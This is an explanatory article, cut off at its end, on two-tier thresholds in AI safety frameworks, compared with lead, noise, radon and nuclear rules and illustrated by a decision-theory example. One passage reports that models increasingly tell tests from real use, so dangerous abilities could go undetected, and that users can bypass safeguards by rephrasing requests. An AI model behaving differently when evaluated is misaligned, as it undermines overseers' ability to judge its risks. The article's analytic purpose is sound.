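# Two-tier thresholds in AI safety: binding action levels and stricter voluntary guidelines

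## What a two-tier threshold is

A two-tier threshold has two levels for one hazard, a binding level that obliges somebody to act when it is crossed and a stricter level that is only advisory. Public-health agencies and workplace regulators set such pairs for contaminants in water and air, typically a legal concentration limit and a lower health guideline. AI companies and legislators now use similar pairs to decide how closely to test an advanced AI model and whether to train it further or release it.

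Two-tier thresholds in AI only loosely resemble those in public health. Some pair law with advice, as the public-health ones do. Others pair a company's promise with its own recommendations, or a mild early response with a severe later one. Distinguishing these types requires a few definitions.

### The parts of a threshold

Every threshold has three parts: a measured quantity, a value fixed in advance, and a response that follows when the measurement reaches that value. Suppose a regulation requires a water company to treat its supply once lead reaches a certain concentration. The concentration of lead is the quantity, the number in the regulation is the value, and treatment is the response.

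*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives two reasons for setting a threshold's value in advance. Some protections take a long time to build, so a company that waits for the danger to appear may not have them ready. Without a prior limit, people also tend to decide case by case and struggle to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) add that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that whatever risk they find is acceptable. Setting the limit earlier prevents this, though they concede that it also gives the company a motive to produce a low risk estimate.

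Measurements can be wrong, so a threshold can fail in two ways. It can produce a false alarm, where something crosses a level or triggers a safeguard although there is no danger, or a miss, where there is danger but nothing crosses a level or triggers a safeguard. Moving the level makes one error less likely and the other more likely. Koessler and colleagues explain that the more people worry about harm, relative to lost benefits and the cost of precautions, the lower they will set a risk limit.

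### Force, trigger and response

Two tiers for the same hazard can differ in force, in how early they trigger, and in how strong a response they demand.

A binding level obliges somebody to act when it is crossed. The duty may come from law, which public authorities can enforce, or from a company's own commitment, which the company largely polices itself. An advisory level is a stricter level, or a stronger response at the same level, that somebody recommends but nobody can enforce.

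An early-warning level is set below a more serious level so that closer examination starts before the serious one is reached. The gap between them is a safety buffer. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose widening the buffer when tests are less precise, and also at higher levels of risk, where a wrong classification does more damage.

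Responses to crossing a threshold range from further review to a complete halt. Under a scheme known as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable", the lower of two levels triggers earlier and requires less than the upper one, but both impose a duty. Koessler and colleagues trace the scheme to a British workplace-safety act of 1974. Risk above the upper level is unacceptable. Between the two levels, the operator may go ahead but must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In British nuclear power, the levels are a one in 10,000 and a one in a million risk of death to a member of the public per plant per year.

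The word "stricter" is ambiguous. A guideline can be stricter than the law because it triggers earlier. For example, a health agency might recommend treating water at half the concentration the law sets. A guideline can also be stricter because it demands more, as when the law requires treatment at some concentration and the agency recommends closing the well at the same level. An early-warning level is stricter in its trigger but milder in its response, since crossing it usually leads to more testing rather than a halt. Anyone who hears that a company has adopted stricter thresholds needs to know which meaning applies and who can hold the company to them.

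### Models, tests, safeguards and frameworks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose model or system whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. The paper also warns that a system trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly overall.

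A capability evaluation is a test or set of tests meant to show whether a model has a given dangerous ability. Some evaluations measure general skill, such as mathematics, that might carry over to dangerous fields. Others measure the danger more directly, for instance by testing how much more a model helps people synthesise a dangerous biological agent than an internet search does. Caputo and colleagues caution that the results are only lower bounds. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw it out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

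When tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, a company may make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as having reached the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers strengthened their protections in 2025 after an early-warning alert or an inconclusive test result.

Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its use and limit access to it. They can also guard against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. None of these measures is completely reliable. Users can sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps, so Bengio and colleagues see a case for layering several safeguards.

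A safety framework is a company's published document stating its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in late 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to publish such documents at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that helped originate the idea, counted twelve published documents in December 2025. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, so not all of them fit the definition neatly.

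Frameworks usually have an if-then form. If a model shows a certain ability, the company applies certain safeguards before going further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two checks. Developers first ask whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, they ask whether safeguards reduce the risk enough for training or release to continue. The first check measures ability before safeguards and the second measures the risk that remains after them, so they are not a strict and a lenient version of one level.

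### Compute, capability and risk

A chemist who tests water measures a concentration, but AI has no equally obvious quantity to measure. The literature discusses three candidates: the computation used to train a model, the model's capabilities, and the estimated risk.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), above which legal duties apply. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 operations. Compute works as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. It is also convenient because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, developers can estimate it before they build the model, and whoever runs the computing facility may be able to verify it.

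The Frontier Model Forum says a compute threshold can miss small but dangerous models, because better algorithms let developers build a risky system with less computation than before. It adds that a threshold can also overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only harmless abilities. The Forum and Koessler and colleagues both conclude that compute is useful as a first filter for picking out models to scrutinize, but too crude to settle whether a risky activity may go ahead.

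*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for giving compute a larger role, as a trigger for pausing development. A compute threshold has an advantage over evaluations, which fail to catch unknown dangers, because it does not require anyone to list the dangers first. But the same threshold would also stop large models that are harmless.

A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as giving substantial help in making a biological weapon, that calls for extra safeguards if an AI model has it. It is the most common kind of threshold in safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum regards it as an effective compromise because capabilities are more closely tied to the danger than compute is and are easier to measure than risk.

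Capability thresholds, however, are often defined in words rather than numbers, so two careful testers could disagree about whether the same model has crossed one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one threshold in an earlier Anthropic framework had a fairly precise quantitative definition, and that the company had not indicated how it would measure even that one.

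Whether a capable model contributes to an attack also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what access they have, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and gave less attention to how likely that was. A threshold set without considering likelihood can be too restrictive.

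A risk threshold limits the harm itself, by stating what combination of likelihood and severity is acceptable. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For the misuse of AI, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, start from a simple product for each route to harm:

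expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the product of the three with AI minus the product without it. In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success cause $20 million of harm. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $30 million, so the model has added $10 million. A risk threshold would set a limit on this added harm.

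Anterola and colleagues also adjust the result for how a company releases the model. Anyone can copy and alter openly published weights, so open release can add more harm than access through a company's own service. The same model may therefore be above a risk threshold under one form of release and below it under another. A capability threshold alone would not reflect this difference, because the model's abilities are the same in both cases.

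Risk thresholds also let a company compare cyber and biological dangers in a common unit, such as deaths or dollars, and allocate its safety effort accordingly. But the estimates are difficult to make, because AI has little history of incidents from which to derive N, P or h. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs for cyber attacks as illustrative, and judge the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a number.

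The baseline can also shift. Some developers count only the risk that a model adds to what is already available, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many small additions, each below the limit, may add up to a large one. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that total risk could rise this way undetected.

Koessler and colleagues propose combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company would define how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. If risk estimates improve, it would be justified in using risk thresholds more directly.

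### Four arrangements compared

The table sorts four common pairs by the three ways in which tiers differ. Its entries describe the usual pattern, and individual cases vary.

| Arrangement | Force | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit beside a health guideline | Law binds at the limit; the guideline is advice | The guideline usually triggers at a lower value | Required action at the limit; recommended action at the guideline |
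| Early-warning level beside a critical one | The company's own commitment | The early-warning level comes first, by the width of the safety buffer | Closer testing, then safeguards or a halt |
| Company commitment beside a recommendation to the industry | The company's own commitment; the recommendation binds nobody | Can be the same capability level | The recommendation can call for stronger measures |
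| Statute beside a voluntary framework | Law binds under the statute; the framework rests on the company's own commitment | Often compute in the statute and capability in the framework | Legal duties such as testing and reporting; promised safeguards or limits on release |

Only two of these arrangements pair law with advice: the legal limit with a health guideline, and the statute with a voluntary framework. The framework counts as advice here because outsiders can't enforce it unless a statute backs it. Early-warning and critical levels both appear in a company's own documents, as do its commitments and its recommendations to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Google, for example, describes certain measures as "recommendations for the industry collectively" and says that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

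Companies can revise such documents, and METR found provisions for doing so in all twelve that it studied. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic, which had listed cyber attacks as a danger without settling on a threshold, dropped the category from version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026. California now legally requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but the developers still define the thresholds.

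## How health and workplace regulators set a binding level and a stricter advisory one

In public health, a government agency usually sets the thresholds and others have to meet them. The agency first sets the advisory level at the amount of a hazard people can take without harm. It then sets the binding level by also considering what existing equipment can achieve, what instruments can measure and what compliance would cost. These practical considerations can only raise the permitted amount, so the binding level is never stricter than the advisory one.

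### From a health goal to a legal limit

The US Safe Drinking Water Act requires this order. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first sets a "maximum contaminant level goal", the highest level at which it knows of no harm to health and expects none, with a margin of safety. It must consider infants, the elderly and people with weak immune systems. It does not consider cost or the limits of detection and treatment, so utilities cannot meet some of the goals.

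The goal is zero for microbes, because swallowing a single one may cause illness. It is also zero for a chemical that may cause cancer if EPA considers no dose safe. For chemicals that do other kinds of harm, EPA starts from a dose in an animal or human study and calculates:

reference dose = study dose ÷ uncertainty factors

drinking-water equivalent level = reference dose × body weight ÷ water drunk per day

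goal = drinking-water equivalent level × share of exposure that comes from water

Suppose the study dose for a hypothetical chemical is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight per day. EPA divides this by an uncertainty factor of 100 to allow for sensitive people and gaps in the evidence, which gives 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. A 70-kilogram adult who drinks two litres of water a day would reach that dose if the water contained 0.35 milligrams per litre. If a fifth of people's exposure comes from water, the goal is a fifth of that concentration, or 0.07 milligrams per litre. An uncertainty factor of 1,000 would lower the goal to 0.007, so its strictness depends a good deal on how cautiously the agency treats what it doesn't know.

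The enforceable number is the "maximum contaminant level", which EPA must set as close to the goal as feasible. Feasible means achievable with the best available technology, taking into account its cost and its performance in the field as well as the laboratory. EPA must also compare the costs and benefits of the proposed limit. If the benefits do not justify the costs, it may relax the limit to the point where they do.

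When no reliable and affordable method can measure a contaminant at the concentrations that matter, EPA requires utilities to follow a procedure, called a "treatment technique", instead of setting a limit. Utilities can comply without showing that their water is below any particular concentration.

Utilities normally have three years to comply with a new standard, and up to two more if they need to build something. EPA reviews each standard every six years, and any revision must maintain or increase the protection of health. This makes a limit easier to tighten than to loosen, which may give the agency reason to be careful about how strict the first limit is.

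EPA also publishes advisory levels that have no binding counterpart. If it decides not to regulate a contaminant, it may issue a health advisory as guidance for officials. Its advisories on PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, have been especially contentious. EPA also recommends limits for contaminants that affect only the taste, smell or look of water, or that discolour teeth or skin. These limits are advisory unless a state adopts them as enforceable standards.

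### Lead in drinking water

EPA's health goal for lead in drinking water is zero. The agency states in *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024) that there is no known safe level and that even low exposure can reduce children's intelligence. Yet lead has no maximum contaminant level. The original 1991 rule combined a treatment technique with an action level of 15 parts per billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Addressing Lead in Drinking Water*.

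Unlike most contaminants, lead often enters the water after the water leaves the treatment plant. EPA cites an estimate that in buildings with a lead service line, the pipe that connects a building to the main under the street, the line contributes 50 to 75% of the lead at the tap. Household plumbing supplies most of the rest. Utilities therefore test water at customers' taps, and the rule uses the 90th percentile of the results.

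Suppose a utility takes ten samples and finds lead at 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 12 and 40 parts per billion. To find the 90th percentile, it multiplies ten by 0.9 and takes the ninth-lowest value, which is 12. That is under an action level of 15 but over one of 10. The home at 40 does not affect either result. An action level for lead is a test of how well a whole system controls corrosion, so a household cannot infer from it that its own water is safe.

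A utility that exceeds the action level must inform the public, explain how people can reduce their exposure, and install or adjust corrosion control, which means treating the water so that less lead dissolves from the pipes. Exceeding the level is not itself a violation, but failing to take these steps is. Since October 2024, utilities have had to notify customers within 24 hours, according to the National League of Cities' *Understanding New Lead and Copper Rule Requirements for Local Governments* (2024). Under the older rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 1996), a utility that still exceeded the level after treating its water also had to replace lead service lines, at least 7% of them a year, according to EPA.

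The 2024 rule lowers the action level to 10 parts per billion and requires utilities to replace nearly all lead service lines within ten years, whatever their test results. EPA explains that the action level will no longer determine whether a utility has to replace pipes, only whether it must treat the water and educate the public sooner. The agency had concluded from more than thirty years of experience that replacement triggered by tap samples did not protect people well enough, because lead pipes release lead even in systems below the action level.

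The rule also changes how utilities sample water. At a home with a lead service line, a utility must test the first and fifth litres drawn from the tap and count the higher result. The two samples are meant to capture water that has been standing in the household plumbing and in the service line. A system that passed under the old method could therefore exceed the same number under the new one, so how strict a level is depends partly on how it is measured.

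A 2021 revision had added a legally binding "trigger level" of 10 parts per billion, below the action level of 15, as an early warning. Utilities between the two would have had to take milder preparatory steps. EPA (2024) dropped the trigger level as "overly complex" before most of the 2021 revision took effect, and lowered the action level itself to 10.

The lower level of 0.010 milligrams per litre (10 parts per billion) is law, but utilities do not have to meet it until 1 November 2027, according to eCFR's *General requirements and action level*. The eCFR is the federal government's online copy of its regulations, cited here as it stood in August 2026. Until the lower level applies, utilities follow most of the rule as it read in July 2020, including the level of 15 parts per billion.

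The American Water Works Association, a trade group for utilities, has challenged the 2024 rule in court. It argues that EPA has no authority over the part of a service line on private property, and that the ten-year deadline is not feasible because labour is scarce and utilities have other infrastructure to repair. The Trump administration chose to defend the rule (Associated Press, *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes*, 2026). EPA replied that it had examined data from dozens of utilities and found that the vast majority could finish in time. In August 2026 the agency issued guidance on finding and replacing the pipes, despite criticism from environmental groups (Willson, *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections*, 2026). A federal court was due to hear the case on 30 September, according to a press release from NRDC, an environmental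 group defending the rule (*Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule*, 2026).

EPA puts the rule's benefits at $13.5 to $25.1 billion a year and its costs at $1.5 to $2 billion. Even if these estimates are right, a utility can agree that the pipes are worth replacing and still object that it can't find the workers to do so by the deadline. The goal of zero doesn't raise this question of feasibility because it isn't binding.

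### One noisy shift, three levels

In the United States, separate agencies handle the binding and advisory levels for workplace hazards, and they disagree about the limit for noise. A 1970 act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to enforce standards and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) to research what the standards should be.

Both express exposure as a dose, a percentage of what they allow in a day:

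D = 100 × C ÷ T

Here C is the number of hours the worker spends at a given sound level and T is the number of hours allowed at that level. The two bodies calculate T differently. L is the sound level in decibels, on a scale weighted to match the sensitivity of the ear:

OSHA: T = 8 ÷ 2^((L − 90)/5)

NIOSH: T = 8 ÷ 2^((L − 85)/3)

OSHA allows eight hours of exposure at 90 decibels and halves the time for every 5 decibels above that. NIOSH allows eight hours at 85 decibels and halves the time for every 3. The increase that halves the allowed time is called the exchange rate. NIOSH uses 3 decibels because an increase of that size doubles the sound's energy, and its *Understanding Noise Exposure Limits* (2016) calls this the equal-energy rule.

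If a worker spends an eight-hour shift beside a machine at a steady 88 decibels, T under OSHA's formula is 8 ÷ 2^(−0.4), or about 10.6 hours, and the dose is 100 × 8 ÷ 10.6, or about 76%. Under NIOSH's formula, T is 8 ÷ 2, or 4 hours, and the dose is 200%. The worker also exceeds OSHA's action level, which is half its permitted dose.

| Level | Time to reach it at 88 decibels | Dose after eight hours | Result |
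|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA limit: 100% of OSHA's dose | 10.6 hours | 76% | Within the limit |
| OSHA action level: 50% of OSHA's dose | 5.3 hours | 76% | Over; legal duties begin |
| NIOSH recommended limit: 100% of NIOSH's dose | 4 hours | 200% | Twice the recommendation; no legal duty follows from it |

eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure* requires employers at the action level to monitor the noise, tell workers the results, offer free hearing tests every year, provide free hearing protectors and give annual training. Employers have to use feasible engineering or administrative controls, such as enclosing the machine or rotating staff, only when the noise is above the limit. If these controls do not reduce exposure enough, employers must supply protectors.

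Below the limit, most workers may also choose whether to wear the protectors. They become compulsory for a worker whose hearing has worsened by an average of 10 decibels at certain frequencies since the first test, unless a physician finds that work is not the cause. Part of the action level's protection therefore starts only after a worker has lost some hearing, but before the loss becomes severe.

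Official documents give both OSHA's action level and NIOSH's recommended limit as an eight-hour average of 85 decibels. The two measures agree for a steady noise at exactly that level over a full shift, but can give different results otherwise. Someone who works at 95 decibels for one hour and spends the rest of the day in quiet has an OSHA dose of 25%, well below the action level, and a NIOSH dose of 126%. The worker has exceeded the recommended limit, but the employer has no duties under the hearing programme.

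The gap between OSHA's and NIOSH's noise limits grows with loudness. AIHA's *Allowable Exposure Time*, a reference page from an association of industrial hygienists, lists two hours at 100 decibels under OSHA's limit and 15 minutes under NIOSH's. Comparing only the headline limits, 90 decibels for OSHA and 85 for NIOSH, would miss most of that difference.

The limit is laxer partly for historical reasons, as OSHA took over 90 decibels from an earlier rule for government contractors. NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998) recounts that the institute proposed 85 in 1972 while acknowledging that it could not determine whether industry had the technical means to comply. OSHA responded in 1974 with a draft that kept the limit at 90, but it never adopted the draft. It added the hearing programme at 85 through amendments in 1981 and 1983. The advice therefore led to milder legal duties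 at the recommended level, but the limit stayed at 90.

In a 1998 reassessment, NIOSH estimated that 8% of workers exposed to 85 decibels over a 40-year working life would lose hearing because of the noise, compared with 25% at 90 decibels. The stricter 85-decibel level is NIOSH's recommendation for what employers should achieve, and unlike a drinking-water goal, it still allows some harm.

Some employers have bound themselves to stricter limits than the law requires. By 1998 the US Army and Air Force had both adopted NIOSH's recommended limit of 85 decibels with a 3-decibel exchange rate, although OSHA's rules required less of them. This made the recommendation binding within the two services, though it did not become law for other employers. Their adoption is some evidence that large organisations can work to the stricter level, at least when they can pay for the controls and order people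 to wear protection.

### Radon in homes

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, collects in buildings and causes lung cancer. The US action level is 4 picocuries per litre of air, or about 148 becquerels per cubic metre (both are units of radioactive decay rate). EPA recommends that people fix a home at or above that level and consider fixing one between 2 and 4 picocuries per litre.

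EPA's "action level" for radon, 4 pCi/L, is advice, and so is its lower tier. No federal law requires homeowners to test for radon or act on the result, and most have no such duty under state law either. EPA recommends repairs more firmly at or above the action level, but it does not regard lower levels as safe.

Feasibility has shaped these numbers even though neither is binding. In 1988 Congress set a long-term goal that the air inside buildings should be as free of radon as the air outside, which averages about 0.4 picocuries per litre. EPA's advice to householders is much less strict because levels below 2 picocuries per litre are hard to reach. An agency that wants people to act on a recommendation has to consider what they can do, much as it would for a law.

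In 2009 the World Health Organization recommended a reference level of 100 becquerels per cubic metre for indoor radon, or no higher than 300 where a country's conditions made 100 unachievable. This is advice to governments, which make a further judgement about what is practical before setting the levels given to householders.

For radon in homes, Britain has an Action Level of 200 becquerels per cubic metre and a Target Level of 100. The health authorities recommend reducing radon in any home at or above the Action Level, and the work should aim for the Target Level. They also advise people between the two levels to consider a reduction, especially if they smoke. A separate target discourages homeowners from doing just enough to get below the Action Level, for example by going from 250 to 190.

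A house with 180 becquerels of radon per cubic metre, or about 4.9 picocuries per litre, is above the American action level but below the British one. EPA would recommend fixing it, and the British authorities would suggest that the owner consider doing so, but neither could require it. British employers have legal duties to control exposure when radon in a workplace exceeds an annual average of 300 becquerels, a binding level that is laxer than either action level for homes.

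### A rule for the gap in British nuclear safety

A factory at 76% of OSHA's noise limit has no duty to make its machines quieter, even if it could do so cheaply. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses nuclear sites, judges them against a basic safety level and a much stricter basic safety objective. Sites have a duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) throughout, including between the two levels.

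For radiation from normal operation, the basic safety level for a member of the public outside the site is 1 millisievert a year, and the objective is 0.02. A millisievert measures radiation dose by its likely effect on health. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 a year, mostly from natural sources. For employees who work with radiation, the level is 20 and the objective is 1. Both safety levels are also legal dose limits. Others, such as those for the risk of accidents, are the regulator's own benchmarks, and their force comes from the ALARP duty and the regulator's power over the licence.

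The word "grossly" in ALARP's test of cost against benefit favours safety. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, mentions factors of about 2 where the risk to the public is low and about 10 where it is high. Under those factors, if an improvement cost £5 million and prevented harm worth £1 million, an operator close to the objective could decline it, but an operator close to the safety level would have to make it. The pressure to improve therefore increases gradually between the objective and the safety level, whereas a single threshold would impose it all at once.

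The objective serves mainly to direct the regulator's attention, although it looks like an advisory level. Once a site meets it, inspectors need not press for more and can spend their time elsewhere. The operator must still make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable, but may lawfully stop before reaching the objective if nothing more is reasonably practicable.

The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on judgement. An inspector can check a noise dose with a meter, but whether £5 million is grossly disproportionate depends on contestable estimates of how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. The operator usually knows more about the plant than the inspector and has a financial interest in the answer. The approach can work for nuclear sites because there are few of them, each with a licence and a regulator able to scrutinise a detailed safety case.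 It would be much harder to apply to tens of thousands of water systems or to every house with radon.

### What the pairs share and where they differ

Exposure below the laxer level is not necessarily safe in any of these cases. EPA enforces an action level for lead while stating that no level is known to be safe, and NIOSH expects a quarter of workers exposed at OSHA's noise limit to lose hearing over a career. The laxer level is what a regulator was prepared to require at a particular time, so a utility or employer cannot prove safety by citing compliance with it.

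Feasibility explains much of the gap between the binding and advisory levels, but who has to show it varies. EPA must establish that a drinking-water limit is feasible before imposing it. NIOSH could recommend a noise limit of 85 decibels without showing that it was feasible, and more than fifty years later OSHA's limit is still 90. In the British nuclear system, the burden falls largely on operators, who must justify leaving out an improvement. This makes strict levels easier to pursue, because the regulator does not have to prove in advance that every site can meet them.

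The legal force of an "action level" varies by field, so readers cannot tell from the term alone who must act or whether anyone must. For lead, an action level creates legal duties and is laxer than the health goal. For noise, it also creates legal duties but is stricter than the limit. For radon in homes, it creates no legal duties. Statisticians use a similar term, "action limit", on charts of repeated measurements, where they pair it with a lower warning limit.

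The stricter number also serves a different purpose in each system. EPA can use its goal of zero lead to measure how far feasibility has moved the legal requirement, but it couldn't if it adjusted the goal for cost. British homeowners use the radon target to judge whether a repair has gone far enough, so builders have to be able to reach it. An agency that wants both to state what is safe and to set a practical target may need two advisory numbers. The US has two for radon, and Congress's goal of matching outdoor air is well below the level at which EPA suggests a repair.

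## Why one noisy measurement calls for two cut-off points

Even an organisation with no concerns about feasibility would want two levels if its measurements were unreliable and it had both a cheap response and an expensive one. Weak evidence can be enough to justify the cheap response but not the expensive one. The organisation can use decision theory to set the two cut-off points if someone can supply the costs and error rates.

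### An invented example

Suppose a company tests each new model for a dangerous ability and gets a single score. The numbers here are invented. Harmless models score 50 on average and dangerous models 70. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of each group score within 10 points of its average. One model in ten is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes 100 units of harm.

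The company has two possible responses. A light one, such as closer monitoring, costs 2 units and averts 60% of the harm from a dangerous model. A heavy one, such as restricting the model to vetted customers, costs 20 units and averts 95%. The company pays these costs even if the model turns out to be harmless. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, the expected totals are:

no response: 100p

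light response: 2 + 40p

heavy response: 20 + 5p

The light response is better than none when p is above 2 ÷ 60, or 3.3%. The heavy response is better than the light one when p is above 18 ÷ 35, or 51%, because it costs 18 units more and averts 35 more units of harm. If the heavy response were the only option, the company should use it whenever p exceeded 20 ÷ 95, or 21%. With the light response available, the company should therefore act sooner, but wait for stronger evidence before using the heavy response.

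This way of setting a threshold comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is ill compares the harm of treating a healthy person with the benefit of treating a sick one. The formula, as given by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, is:

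threshold = harm of needless treatment ÷ (harm of needless treatment + net benefit of needed treatment)

For the light response, the harm is 2 and the net benefit is 60 − 2 = 58, which again gives 2 ÷ 60.

### From probabilities to test scores

The company sees a score rather than a probability. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

odds of danger after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

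The likelihood ratio is the rate at which dangerous models get a given score divided by the rate at which harmless ones do. With these two bell curves, the ratio for a score of s is e^((s − 60)/5). At 60, midway between the two averages, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. Every additional 5 points multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

A model that scores 70, the average for dangerous models, has only a 45% chance of being dangerous. Harmless models rarely score that high, but there are nine times as many of them as dangerous ones. People who look only at the score tend to forget the base rate, the share of dangerous models in the whole group.

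Solving for the score gives:

cut-off score = 60 + 5 × ln(9 × p ÷ (1 − p))

Here 9 is the number of harmless models for each dangerous one. With the two probabilities found above, the light response starts at a score of about 54 and the heavy one at about 71. If the company tests 1,000 models, it can expect roughly these results:

| Score | Response | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
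| Below 54 | None | 6 | 590 |
| 54 to 71 | Light | 48 | 294 |
| Above 71 | Heavy | 46 | 16 |

The lower cut-off catches about 94 of the 100 dangerous models, but it also produces 310 false alarms, so more than three-quarters of its alarms are false. The upper cut-off produces 46 true alarms and only 16 false ones. The other 54 dangerous models fall below it, but 48 of them still get the light response.

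Together, the two tiers reduce the total loss from 10,000 units with no response to roughly 4,650. Using only the light response, above 54, would result in a loss of about 5,150. Using only the heavy response, at its own best cut-off of 64, would result in a loss of about 6,000. The worst combination is the heavy response at the lower cut-off, where the loss is about 9,100, only slightly less than with no response. The 310 false alarms account for 6,200 of those units, compared with 620 when the response is light.

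When danger is rare, a stricter level will produce mostly false alarms even if the test is reasonably good, so the response to crossing it has to impose little burden. Koessler and colleagues suggest such responses for AI, including notifying the board of directors or running more in-depth evaluations.

Before any test, each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 3.3% that justifies the light response. Without a test, the company should therefore give every model the light response, at a total cost of 6,000. The test mainly lets the company exempt models that score below the lower cut-off of 54, which include 590 harmless models and 6 dangerous ones.

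### Better tests, rarer dangers and different costs

Signal detection theory separates the quality of a test from the choice of cut-off. Quality depends on how far apart the two averages are relative to the spread of scores, here 20 ÷ 10 = 2 standard deviations. A more precise test can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas moving the cut-off reduces one only by increasing the other.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the best cut-offs.

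| Assumption changed | Light response from | Heavy response from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 71 |
| 1% of models are dangerous, not 10% | 66 | 83 |
| 30% of models are dangerous | 47 | 65 |
| A dangerous release causes 1,000 units of harm, not 100 | 42 | 56 |
| The light response costs 10, not 2 | 63 | 66 |
| The standard deviation is 5, not 10 | 59 | 63 |

If only 1% of models were dangerous and the company kept its lower cut-off at 54, it would get about 36 false alarms for each true one. Moving the cut-off to 66 would reduce that to about eight, but a third of the dangerous models would then score below it. The right cut-off depends on which models are tested. A company that tests only its most capable models probably faces a higher base rate than a regulator screening every model on the market, so the two could reasonably set different cut-offs for the same test.

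As the cost of the light response rises, the two cut-offs move closer together until they meet at about 12.6 units. Above that cost, the company should have a single threshold for the heavy response. A more precise test also narrows the gap, and with a perfect test one cut-off would be enough. Halving the standard deviation reduces the middle band from 17 points to about 4, and the false alarms at the lower cut-off from 310 to about 40.

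### When the light response is another test

The light response can be a further test instead of a safeguard. A doctor with access to another test can send the patient home, test, or treat immediately. de Rooij and colleagues explain that an imperfect test splits the single treatment threshold in two. Testing can change the decision only between these thresholds, because below the lower one even a positive result would not make treatment worthwhile, and above the upper one even a negative result would not rule it out.

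A study of suspected tuberculosis in patients with HIV inferred the treatment threshold from clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases. For a stable hospital patient, clinicians would treat without a test if the probability of tuberculosis was at least about 80%. When a rapid genetic test was available, the two thresholds were 8% and 97%. For an unstable patient, who might die without treatment, the single threshold without a test was 3.4%, and the two thresholds with one were 0.08% and 23%. Both fell because missing a case would do more harm.

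An AI company can use the same calculation to check whether a further evaluation is worth running after an early warning. If the company would restrict the model whatever the result, the evaluation can't improve that decision, though it may still be useful for research.

People's intuitive thresholds can differ widely from calculated ones. For one form of tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues found calculated thresholds of around 2–3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. The researchers suggest that doctors mind causing harm more than allowing it. In a Rwandan study of 28 health workers, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the workers' intuitive threshold of 52.5%. The doctors may have been too cautious about treating, or the formula may have left out something that mattered to them. An AI company that sets its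 levels by intuition could have a similar gap between the harms it says it fears and the evidence it requires before acting.

### Warning and action limits in quality control

Industrial quality control also uses paired limits. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s, plots repeated measurements of a process that is meant to stay constant. Charts commonly have warning limits two standard deviations from the average and action limits at three.

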